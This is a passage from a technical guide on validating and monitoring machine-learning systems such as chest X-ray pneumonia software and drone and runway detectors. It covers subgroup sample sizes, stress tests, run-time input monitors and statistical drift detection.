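If the requirement is a failure rate below 1%, shown with 95% confidence, each combination needs 299 tests without a failure. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of passing n tests without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. Testing all 243 combinations would take 243 × 299 = 72,657 tests.

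Even that total is too low, because a system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, would get through 299 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. If the rate were exactly 1% in every combination, about 12 of the 243 combinations would still pass by chance.

Pairwise testing is the usual way to save effort. The tester chooses combinations so that every pair of levels occurs together at least once. NIST gives an example with four on/off settings, where five of the 16 possible configurations contain every pair. The five X-ray conditions have 90 pairs of levels, and 11 combinations can cover them all. At 299 tests per combination, that makes 3,289 tests instead of the 72,657 needed to cover every combination.

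The case for pairwise testing comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures. For example, a program might crash only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. NIST has never seen a failure that required more than six parameters.

Pairwise coverage can still miss failures in a trained model. The five conditions form 270 triples of levels, and 11 combinations can contain at most 110 of them, so mild pneumonia in a large patient on an underexposed film may well go untested. A bug in ordinary software also tends to appear every time its conditions are met, so one test finds it, but a model that misses 40% of films in some combination will pass a single test there 60% of the time.

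Another difficulty is that pairwise test sets tend to include each level about equally often, regardless of how common it is in use. In a small experiment in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024), test sets that covered combinations of three or four levels resembled the training data even less than those that covered pairs.

Weighting the results of a balanced test by the mix of cases at a given site can correct the average. If half of the pneumonia cases in the test are severe, version 2.1 of the X-ray software scores 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.86. Weighting the same results by the original mix gives 0.90, and weighting them by the walk-in clinic's mix gives 0.82. Wiesbrock recommends weighting for existing test results but warns that it changes their statistical significance. If only ten of the test cases were mild, those ten would carry 70% of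 the weight in the clinic's figure.

A developer should therefore use pairwise combinations to look for failures, and estimate performance from a random sample of the expected cases. The few combinations in which a failure would do serious harm each need their own full sample.

### Showing that a subgroup meets the limit

The X-ray software misses one in ten cases of pneumonia even under good conditions, so a test that allows no failures is useless for it. The developer has to count the misses and calculate how much chance could have affected the result.

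Suppose 40 of the patients with pneumonia have a pacemaker, and the software flags 36 of them. The observed sensitivity is 0.90, comfortably above 0.85. The Wilson formula, a standard one for proportions, gives the two ends of the confidence interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.90, n is 40, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 0.77 to 0.96, so the data don't show whether the software meets the limit for these patients.

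If the observed sensitivity stayed at exactly 0.90, the lower end of the interval would reach 0.85 at 196 cases. But a system whose true sensitivity is 0.90 will score below that in about half of all tests, so a sensible plan needs more. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number:

n = (a √(p(1 − p)) + b √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

In this formula, p is the expected failure rate (0.10) and p₀ is the highest acceptable one (0.15). Setting a to 0.84 gives a system that fails at rate p an 80% chance of passing, and setting b to 1.96 gives a system that fails at rate p₀ a 2.5% chance. With these values, the test needs 363 cases. The hospital sees that many pneumonia patients in about 18 days, but it might wait years for 363 patients with pacemakers.

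Published studies have the same shortage. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested one program on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. The program found 19 of 21 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 90% with an interval from 71% to 97%. One hospital contributed none of the 21 and another contributed only one. For consolidation, a shadow that pneumonia often causes, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 86% between hospitals, but one hospital had only 14 films showing it. Basar and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory and call for local validation, which seems right.

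An overall pass can't make up for a missing subgroup result. Wiesbrock's example is a detector for people on railway tracks that may miss at most one person in 100 million. If it misses two in 100 million people with dark skin and almost nobody with light skin, the average for equal numbers of each just meets the requirement, even though the detector doesn't meet it for people with dark skin. The requirement therefore has to apply to each group. For the pacemaker patients, the developer can pool films from several hospitals. Until it has enough films, the record should list these patients as an untested region, with the 36 out of 40 beside the entry.

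### Across the edge

The developer needs test cases from both sides of each condition limit. It helps to test the check that enforces the limit separately from the model. The check should hold back the film of a 17-year-old. To study the model, the developer can switch the check off in a test copy and run the film anyway. If sensitivity is already falling among patients who stand but lean heavily on a support, the limit on posture is too generous.

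The aim of testing beyond the limits is to learn how the system fails. NIST recommends stress-testing the system beyond its known limitations, in consultation with experts in the field, and testing it under conditions like those of past incidents. It also recommends recording the conditions under which the system has been shown to fail safely.

Bedside films are the obvious stress test for the X-ray software. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues ran such a test when they compared two commercial programs on 1,707 X-rays, 329 of them from portable machines. They used CT scans to confirm what was there.

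| | Standard films | Portable films |
|---|---|---|
| Program A: sensitivity for fluid around the lungs | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Program B: sensitivity for fluid around the lungs | 72.3% | 44.7% |
| Program A: specificity for airspace disease | 94.8% | 82.1% |
| Program B: specificity for airspace disease | 94.4% | 86.1% |

On portable films, program A wrongly flagged airspace disease, which includes consolidation, in 18% of the cases without it, up from 5%. Radiologists would notice that within days. Program B's other failure was missing more than half of the fluid, which is harder to notice because the program flags nothing when it misses a finding. A hospital could perhaps tolerate false alarms for a while, but if it relies on program B to find fluid, it should not use the program on portable films at all. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues studied a single referral hospital and could not disclose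 the names or versions of the programs, so a buyer would have to repeat the comparison.

### Setting a limit from a stress test

Stress tests can also show where to set a limit. For cars, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) proposes stating the safety requirement in numbers and then finding the conditions under which the system satisfies it. The same idea works for the X-ray software with a condition that varies by degree, such as underexposure. A film taken with too little radiation is grainy, and the record has no limit on underexposure yet.

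The developer takes 400 pneumonia films, adds noise to imitate lower and lower exposures, and runs the software on every version:

| Exposure below normal | Flagged, of 400 | Sensitivity | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 362 | 0.905 | 0.872 |
| 10% | 360 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| 20% | 356 | 0.890 | 0.856 |
| 30% | 352 | 0.880 | 0.844 |
| 40% | 340 | 0.850 | 0.812 |
| 50% | 316 | 0.790 | 0.747 |

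On a graph of these results against exposure, the lower end of the interval for sensitivity meets the performance limit of 0.85 at about 25%, and the condition limit should go there. The measured sensitivity meets 0.85 at 40%, but that is too high for the condition limit because the true sensitivity at that point is about as likely to be below 0.85 as above it. A cautious developer would choose 20%, the last level it tested that passed.

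More evidence widens the permitted range, even when the software is no better. With 1,600 films and the same sensitivities, the crossing moves from 25% to about 34%. A developer who finds a limit too restrictive can therefore try collecting more films before retraining the model.

Performance may dip and recover between two tested levels, so test levels should be close together where the performance curve bends. In a study that Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues cite, radiologists found 82% of the 10 mm nodules in a model of a chest, 66% of the 8 mm ones and 14% of the 5 mm ones. Anyone who had tested only 10 mm and 8 mm would have badly misjudged the detection rate at 5 mm.

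The curve also depends on everything the developer held constant. These 400 films have the original mix of severe and mild cases, and at the walk-in clinic the software scores below 0.85 even at normal exposure. The developer should repeat the test with the other conditions at their least favourable permitted values, then confirm the limit on new films, because a limit picked from one set of results tends to look slightly too good on that set.

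### When simulated conditions can stand in for real ones

The developer had good reason to add the noise by computer, since nobody should take deliberately poor X-rays of sick patients. Low exposure is also well suited to simulation, because engineers understand how noise arises when less radiation reaches the detector, and they can check the simulated noise against X-rays of a plastic chest taken at reduced settings.

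A realistic-looking simulated image isn't sufficient, because the software may respond to details that people overlook. It is better to compare the software's results on simulated and real films. Suppose the software flags 89% of pneumonia films with a simulated 20% underexposure, and the hospital finds 100 real ones in its archive, all accidentally underexposed by about 20% and otherwise similar to the test films. If the software flags 89 of them, the results support the simulation at that level. If it flags 75, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.82 and excludes the simulated result of 0.89, so the simulation understates the effect of underexposure and the developer can't use it to set the limit. Agreement at 20% is also weak evidence of agreement at 50%, so the real films should span the range in which the limit may fall.

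Posture is much harder to simulate. When a patient is lying down, fluid spreads out behind the lungs, and the heart looks larger because the beam usually enters from the front. Rotating an upright film doesn't reproduce these changes, so the developer needs real bedside films. The developer also needs real people to test anything that depends on how staff respond.

Simulated failures deserve more weight than simulated successes. If the runway detector fails in a flight simulator's fog, its developer has a good reason to keep fog out of the stated conditions, whereas a success there is a reason to collect images from real approaches in fog.

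## Checking each input while the system runs

A limit on underexposure protects patients only if something holds back the underexposed films. Engineers use a run-time monitor to do this. Some monitors compare recorded facts, such as the patient's age, with the stated operating conditions. Others compare the input with the training data, or look for signs that the model has made a mistake.

### From a written limit to working code

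The simplest monitor is a list of rules. The hospital can write each of its technical limits as a rule, such as "hold back if scanner = B and age > 75", and add another for empty fields.

This kind of monitor always gives the same answer for the same film, and a radiographer can read every line of it. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify such monitors, which is hard to do with a neural network.

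Mistakes tend to occur in how a rule reads the data. Medical image files usually store age as three digits and a letter, such as 045Y for 45 years. A rule that reads only the digits will treat a two-year-old recorded as 024M, for 24 months, as an adult of 24.

Torens and colleagues had a similar problem when they translated their drone's limits into a monitoring language called RTLola. The altitude range became four triggers, with violations at 20 and 50 m and warnings at 25 and 45 m. But the specification gave altitude in metres above the ground, while the flight log recorded it in millimetres above sea level. If the airfield is 180 m above sea level, the lower limit has to be written as 200,000 in the code. If it were left at 20, the trigger would never fire, however low the drone flew.

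The same code can check old log files or monitor a flight in progress. The team tried it on logs from real flights and on a simulated Boeing 737 that they deliberately steered outside its limits.

The hospital needs to check each film only once, but a moving system can leave its limits halfway through a task. Fraunhofer's *Narrow frame provides safety* gives the example of a self-parking function that is allowed to operate only on one campus. The car has to continuously compare its actual conditions with the specification to detect when it leaves the campus.

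A rule monitor checks only the fields in a file, not the image. If a radiographer forgets to change the position field from "upright" after the previous patient, the monitor accepts a bedside film.

### Comparing an input with the training data

To catch the mislabelled bedside film, a monitor has to examine the image. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, reduced each picture from a drone's camera to four numbers:

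- Brightness is the average grey value, from 0 for black to 1 for white.
- Saturation measures how strong the colours are.
- Entropy measures how widely the pixels spread over the possible grey values. It is low in a flat, hazy picture.
- The edge value is the share of pixels at which the grey value changes sharply.

The team calculated these numbers for every training image, fitted a curve to each property and chose cut-offs where the training data became too sparse to trust. If the cut-offs remove 1% of the training images at each end of each property, the four checks together will reject at most 8% of new images from the same source.

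Separate checks overlook odd combinations, just as separate ranges do in a written specification. The Mahalanobis distance d takes the relations between properties into account:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x holds the properties of the new image and μ their averages in the training data. The matrix Σ records how much each property varies and how the properties vary together. Suppose brightness and entropy in X-rays have a correlation of 0.8, so that bright films usually have high entropy. A film that is two standard deviations above average in both lies at a distance of 2.1. A film that is two standard deviations above average in brightness and two below in entropy lies at 6.3, although it would pass a separate check on each property.

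Engineers can apply the same formula to features, the numbers that a model's inner layers compute from an image. Features describe shapes and content that brightness cannot capture. Dario and colleagues classify feature-based methods as error detectors because an unusual feature value can come from an unusual image or from an ordinary one that the model has processed incorrectly.

Checks based on a model's features can also fail, because a model learns only what it needs for its task and may ignore what makes an image unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Feature distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to tell a dog from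 a cat. A pneumonia model may likewise have no feature that records which side the heart is on.

### Twelve flights over an airfield

In the drone study, a team from the German Aerospace Center tested its monitors in October 2022. The team flew a six-rotor drone 12 times over an airfield, where mannequins stood in for people on a landing pad. One monitor checked altitude, speed, camera angle and location against fixed limits, and another checked the four image properties. The software marked the detector's output as trustworthy only if both monitors accepted the input.

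The team deliberately flew several flights outside the limits, for example at 80 m or with the camera tilted by 45°. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Across all flights, 74% of the detector's boxes contained a person, and the detector found 51% of the people. On images inside the limits, those figures rose to 96% and 87%.

The limits clearly exclude conditions in which the detector does badly. It is less clear how well the detector works just beyond them, such as at 55 m, because the flights above the limit were at 80 m. Torens and colleagues don't report how many correct detections the limits would discard. Even inside the limits, the detector missed 13% of the people, which is far too many if the aircraft relies on it to avoid landing on someone.

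For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so it stayed within its limits on altitude, speed and camera angle. Brightness, saturation and entropy also looked normal. The blur showed only in the edge value, which stayed at or below 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the comparison flights.

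The team chose the four properties after interviewing experts in machine perception. If it had left out edges, the monitor would have accepted the blurred pictures. The hospital also has to choose which properties to monitor. It can choose better by listing the faults it fears, such as blur or dead pixels, and checking that each one changes at least one property.

The monitors' results appeared on an operator's screen but did not reach the autopilot, so the test did not show whether an alert would have stopped a landing in time.

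### Looking for signs of an error

Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, and the easiest way to look for errors is to reject answers with a low score. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* tested this on software that detects bleeding in the brain. The AUC was 0.797 for all scans and 0.865 for those with a confidence above 60%. Radiologists would have had to review 73 more scans, about 2.5% of the total.

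Rejecting inputs with low confidence scores is worthwhile, but the score comes from the same model that makes the mistakes. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs can label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with cut-offs that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, those cut-offs also accepted more than 60% of images of unfamiliar things.

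A box monitor instead checks values computed inside the model. Engineers record the values that one layer produces for each training example the model gets right, then group similar sets of values. The lowest and highest values of every feature in a group form a box. If a group's values range from 0.2 to 0.6 on one feature and from 1.1 to 1.9 on another, an answer with values of 0.4 and 2.3 falls outside that box. The monitor rejects an answer that lies outside every box.

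Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that box monitors work better when engineers build the boxes only from training examples that the model gets right. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but outliers like these can make a box much larger. Across their experiments, leaving out the misclassified examples raised the average share of errors that the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Box monitors still miss errors whose values look ordinary, and they have nothing to examine when an object detector reports no object.

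Several models can check each other. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to find bleeding in the brain and compared their answers with those of a commercial product. This needs no access to the product's workings, so a hospital could use it on software whose maker keeps them secret. On 2,919 scans the results were:

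| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

Disagreement revealed 454 of the product's 592 errors. In the other 138, about 23%, all five models made the same mistake, mostly on very faint bleeds or on harmless features that look like bleeding. Similar models trained for the same task tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so five of them provide less evidence than five independent opinions would.

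An alert at every disagreement would also have been wrong for 848 of 1,302 scans. Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter thresholds. For example, if the product called a scan clear, they advised less confidence in that result only when all five models disagreed with it. The method needs many scans to set up. The team trained its models on 18,370, and the benefit levelled off only after about 10,000.

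Consistency checks use knowledge of the task to catch implausible outputs. A runway can't jump from one side of the picture to the other between two frames, or have the proportions of a football pitch. For X-rays, which come one at a time, the hospital could run the software on a film and on a slightly brighter copy, and raise an alert if the software flags only one of them. These checks miss errors that are consistent, such as when a detector mistakes a highway for a runway in every frame.

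### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on the detector that finds runways in pictures from an approaching aircraft. They trained the detector on 6,410 of the 7,868 training images inside the specified ranges and tuned it on the other 1,458. The first group showed 22 runways, and the second showed five others. Images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have made the detector look better than it was.

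The test set had 2,212 simulated images of 79 new runways, including some from outside the ranges. For each image, the team divided the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two boxes covered. They counted a value below 0.7 as an error, along with any missed runway. By this strict standard, the detector erred on 20.2% of the images.

The three monitors worked in sequence. A rule monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. An image-property monitor then applied cut-offs to brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, and a box monitor examined the detector's last layer. Dario and colleagues measured the safety gain (errors the monitors rejected), the residual hazard (errors they let through) and the availability cost (correct results they rejected), each as a share of all images. The last column below follows from the other three.

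| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Rules | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Rules and boxes | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors nearly halved the undetected errors, from 20.2% of images to 10.5%. But they also rejected correct results on 31.1% of all images, or 39% of the images the detector had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that this makes availability too low for safety-critical use.

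The last column shows that when the monitors accepted an image, the detector was still wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have cut undetected errors to 12.0%, so most of the improvement came from using the detector less often. Dario and colleagues present the results as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, because their separate gains nearly add up, but the gains from random rejections would nearly add up too.

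The box monitor was the most selective, and 38% of the images it rejected contained errors. Only 22% of the images rejected by the rule monitor did, which is hardly more than the detector's overall error rate. The detector did almost as well outside the specified ranges as inside them, so even a monitor that enforced those ranges perfectly could not remove many errors.

### When the pictures are damaged

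In a second experiment, the team altered every test image in five ways (brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur) at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the rule monitor could not react. A selection of the results shows how differently the other two behaved:

| Damage | Detector's errors | Errors past image properties | Errors past boxes | Errors past both | Correct results that the pair rejected |
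|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 19.2% | 12.6% | 35.1% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.9% | 67.2% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 32.6% | 27.5% | 21.4% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 76.9% | 0.0% | 18.4% |

The image-property monitor let no errors through under noise because it rejected almost every image. With light noise, the detector still handled 68% of the images correctly. Dario and colleagues accept the rejection of images the detector can handle on the grounds that such damage is rare.

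Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's errors, but the image-property monitor rejected only 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same share as of undamaged ones. The monitor cannot detect damage that doesn't change the four image properties it measures, however much that damage affects the detector.

The box monitor did badly under heavy noise, when it was most needed, catching only 4.7 of the 81.6 percentage points of error. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the model's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. Heavy noise may also prevent the detector from finding any runway, leaving the monitor with nothing to check. Either way, engineers should check the image before relying on signals from inside the model.

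### The dispute over unfamiliar inputs

Much research on run-time monitors measures how well they recognise inputs unlike the training data. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target because a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong answers. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images on 27 test collections and two networks. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the experiments. It did worse with blur, changes in brightness and images altered to mislead the network.

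It missed them because networks also make mistakes on familiar images. This matters more in the hospital than in those experiments, because nearly every film there is familiar. The software makes about 40 errors a day (two missed cases and 38 wrong flags), and a perfect detector of bedside films would prevent none of the errors the software makes on films of standing patients.

"Unfamiliar" also has no clear boundary. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nobody can say at which step the images stopped resembling the training data, but it is usually much easier to establish whether an answer is right.

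Li and colleagues go further and argue that common methods don't detect unfamiliar inputs either. Feature distance measures how far an input's features are from those in training, and a confidence score measures the model's uncertainty about which label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. More training data can even make ensembles worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, because their members may come to agree about images unlike any in their training data.

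*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that a model used for landing aircraft can give a confident answer on a valid-looking image without having detected the features the answer should be based on. It proposes checking directly whether the model has detected those features.

Engineers can also train a monitor on the model's actual failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for a detector that finds people in photographs. Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model, and learns to make the two match when the detector has found everybody. A poor match raises an alert. The team set each monitor to reject 5% of the images that the detector handled correctly, then measured the share of people found in the images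 it accepted:

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 24.9% |
| Best of three unfamiliarity detectors | 65.5% | 68.3% | 34.1% |
| Trained on failures | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% |

The unfamiliarity detectors were almost useless on ordinary photographs, as Guérin's argument would lead us to expect. But one of them beat the failure-trained monitor on sketches, which look nothing like the training data. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours their monitor, because it learned from labelled failures and the detectors did not. Their monitor also requires running a second large network on every image. A developer with enough labelled failures should still train a monitor on them, and keep a separate check for inputs far from anything in the training data.

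Safety engineers can reply to Guérin that a safety claim covers only the conditions it names and cannot be assumed to hold outside them, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. On this view, rejecting a bedside film is right even if the software would have read it correctly, because the hospital could not have known that beforehand. The availability cost in the runway experiment counts every such rejection as a false alarm, so it is an unfair measure of a monitor meant to enforce the limits.

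The reply works for stated conditions. It is weaker for a film that meets all of them but looks unusual, because the hospital then withholds software validated for such patients. A system also cannot always stop when an input looks unusual. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car on a highway, which cannot switch off its vision. It adds that developers can only test detectors of unfamiliar inputs on examples, so the monitor needs as much evidence as the model itself.

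If a monitor enforces a stated condition, the hospital should therefore score it by how many films outside that condition it stops. If a vendor sells a monitor to catch errors, the hospital should ask how well the monitor catches them and what the error rate is among the cases it accepts.

### How many alerts are right

Suppose that the posture field in the image files proves unreliable, and the hospital buys a monitor that recognises films outside the stated conditions from the picture. It detects 95% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. If 2% of the 400 daily films lie outside the conditions, a day looks like this on average:

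- Films outside the conditions: 8, of which the monitor rejects 8 × 0.95 = 7.6.
- Films inside the conditions: 392, of which the monitor rejects 392 × 0.05 = 19.6.

That makes about 27 alerts, of which fewer than eight (28%) are correct. The same calculation applies to the software's own flags, whose value depends on how common pneumonia is.

A vendor could honestly advertise a much better figure for the same monitor, because 95% of its alerts would be right in a test with equal numbers of films inside and outside the conditions. Huang, Wan and Ou measured this effect in *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), using a program that searched share-price data for reactions to economic announcements. On average, 95.5% of the program's detections were correct on two lists of dates that consisted mostly or entirely of real announcements, compared with 18.3% on a list where only about one date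 in ten was real.

Adding monitors can raise the false-alarm rate. If three independent monitors each wrongly reject 5% of good films, and any one of them can reject a film, together they reject 14% of good films. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of detectors for AI-generated images had 9.4 times the false-alarm rate of one detector used alone. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the combination's alerts would be correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

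False alarms also lower the performance of the whole system, because a pneumonia film that the monitor wrongly holds back gets no flag. If this happens to 5% of pneumonia films from patients inside the stated conditions, sensitivity for those patients falls from 0.90 to 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, just above the hospital's limit of 0.85. In practice the rate may be higher. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a detector calibrated on training data raised 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended. If the 5% rate rose by the same factor, to 9.7%, sensitivity would be 0.81, which is below the limit. The hospital would miss this drop if it calculated sensitivity only from the films that the software processed. It should set the monitor's cut-offs on its own recent films and include the held-back films when it calculates sensitivity.

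A monitor for missed pneumonia has the same problem. On an average day the software leaves 344 films unflagged, two of them with pneumonia. A monitor that caught 95% of these misses and wrongly flagged 5% of the other films would raise 19 alerts, of which 1.9 would be correct. With the 56 films the software already flags, the radiologist would have 75 urgent films and time for only 60.

Fang and colleagues found that the prevalence of bleeding can determine whether such alerts are worthwhile. They looked at scans that the commercial product had classified as clear, and assumed that a radiologist would correct every error the monitor flagged. When 30% of all scans showed bleeding, accuracy improved by 3.4%, with false alarms on 1.1% of scans. When 5% showed bleeding, accuracy improved by 0.41%, with false alarms on 1.4%.

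Whether 28% is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. If a rejected film joins the ordinary queue, 27 alerts a day take no extra staff time. If a radiographer has to spend two minutes on each, they take almost an hour a day, including about 40 minutes on films with nothing wrong. For half of the alerts to be right without detecting fewer problem films, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 1.9%.

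### Conditions that no sensor observes

All these monitors depend on measurements, but for some conditions there are none. Torens and colleagues hold that nobody can safely use the AI component if no sensor can establish whether the system is within its operating conditions, or if a sensor needed to do so fails during a flight. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude nearly every system, because some relevant condition, such as the position of a patient's heart, always goes unmeasured.

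A system can sometimes use outside sources for conditions it can't measure itself. A drone without a rain sensor, for example, can use a weather service. Such sources have delays and gaps, so an hour-old weather report may not describe the cloud ahead.

It is often better to arrange the work so that the condition holds without checking each input. The German team kept its drone inside a virtual fence around part of the airfield, partly because the ground there looked uniform. The team therefore had to track only the drone's position and needed no sensor for backgrounds. The hospital could control posture in a similar way. If one of its X-ray rooms has a wall stand but no table or bed, it can accept films from that room alone and ignore the unreliable field.

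A third option is to use one measurement as a substitute for another, provided that someone has tested how well it works. In the runway experiment, the rule monitor had no weather data, but the image-property monitor could serve as a substitute. It rejected 95% of the images with heavy fog, 79% of those with medium fog and 40% of those with light fog, compared with 19% of the clear ones. If a company relied on it to screen out foggy images, six in ten light-fog images would still reach the detector, which would be wrong on about a quarter of those that got through. The company's record should give those rates next to the words "no fog".

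## Detecting a fall in performance over time

A run-time monitor checks one input at a time, so it can miss a change that shows only across many inputs. At the walk-in clinic, for example, sensitivity fell to 0.82 because more of the patients had mild pneumonia. The training data included many mild cases, so a monitor that compares each film with that data would have accepted nearly all of them. A slow change, such as an ageing detector losing 1% of its contrast each month, is just as hard to catch because each film looks much like the one before it.

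If the hospital compared a whole month of films with the developer's test films and raised an alert whenever the two groups differed, many of the alerts would be for harmless differences. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a model that separates two classes that lie far apart. When the share of the first class drops from 70% to 30%, the model still classifies nearly every case correctly.

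The choice of method depends mainly on how many labels the hospital gets and how soon, because only labels can show directly whether a shift is harmful.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the hospital learns the final diagnosis of every patient. It wants to notice if sensitivity falls from 0.90 to its limit of 0.85. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The formula for planning a subgroup test also gives the number of pneumonia cases needed here:

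n = (1.645 √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 √(0.85 × 0.15))² / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 253

At 20 cases a day, that takes 13 days. The hospital raises an alert if the software flagged fewer than 220 of the 253.

Smaller falls take much longer to detect. A fall to 0.875 needs about 950 cases, or 48 days. Falls that affect only a rare group also take longer to detect. If one case in five comes from scanner B, the hospital needs 64 days to collect 253 cases from that scanner. Meanwhile, sensitivity on scanner B could drop from 0.88 to 0.70 and overall sensitivity would still be 0.86, above the limit. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues point out in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) that failures often stay hidden like this unless somebody looks at subgroups.

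Factories have long used control charts for the same purpose. The hospital plots its sensitivity each week and draws a line three standard deviations below the expected value of 0.90. With 140 cases a week, one standard deviation is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 140) = 0.025, so the line is at 0.824. The weekly figure falls below the line by chance about once in six years. But if true sensitivity fell to 0.85, the weekly figure would be below the line only about one week in five, so the hospital would wait five weeks on average for an alert.

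The weekly chart is slow because it treats each week separately. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines evidence across weeks. Each missed case adds ln(0.15 / 0.10) = 0.405 to a score, each flagged case subtracts ln(0.90 / 0.85) = 0.057, and the score never goes below zero. If the hospital raises an alert when the score reaches 6, false alarms are about as rare as with the weekly chart, but the hospital detects the fall to 0.85 in about three weeks.

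### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The 13-day test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the hospital runs it. The hospital would run it 28 times a year, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76%. To lower the yearly chance to 5%, the hospital would need about 500 cases per test and would get a result only every 25 days.

Checking the accumulated results every day and raising an alert as soon as they become significant can cause more false alarms than the test's stated error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with an ordinary statistical bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they kept checking as the data grew to 1,000 observations, the share of runs in which the bound had failed at least once soon passed 10%.

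A user can divide the 10% among the checks, for instance by giving each check half the allowance of the one before. The tenth check then gets only 0.01%. In the simulation, bounds built this way stopped getting tighter as data arrived, so they would detect very little.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold at all times together. Their test has three steps:

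1. From the original test results, calculate an upper bound U on the baseline error. The chance that the true error is higher than U is at most δ₁.
2. As labelled cases arrive, keep updating a lower bound L on the average error since monitoring began. The chance that L is ever too high is at most δ₂.
3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε, where ε is the rise in error that the user will tolerate.

A false alarm can happen only if one of the bounds is wrong, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂, however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone checks the results. This holds even if labels arrive late or in batches. The test works with any model and any pattern of drift, as long as the loss on each case has a fixed range (say, 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one) and the cases are independent. In a hospital, independence is the assumption less likely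 to hold, because one badly adjusted scanner can spoil a whole afternoon's films.

The user can also replace U + ε with a fixed limit. The hospital would then raise an alarm when the lower bound on the share of missed cases exceeds 0.15, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.85.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network that reads handwritten digits, which they distorted in several ways. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently set off the alarm, although this looks like the mildest distortion to a person. In photographs with three levels of fog, only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. They also ran an older kind of test, which checks for any departure from a stable stream of data. It behaved similarly under slow drift whether or not the drift was harmful, so its user could not have told the two cases apart.

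### When a good record hides a sudden fall

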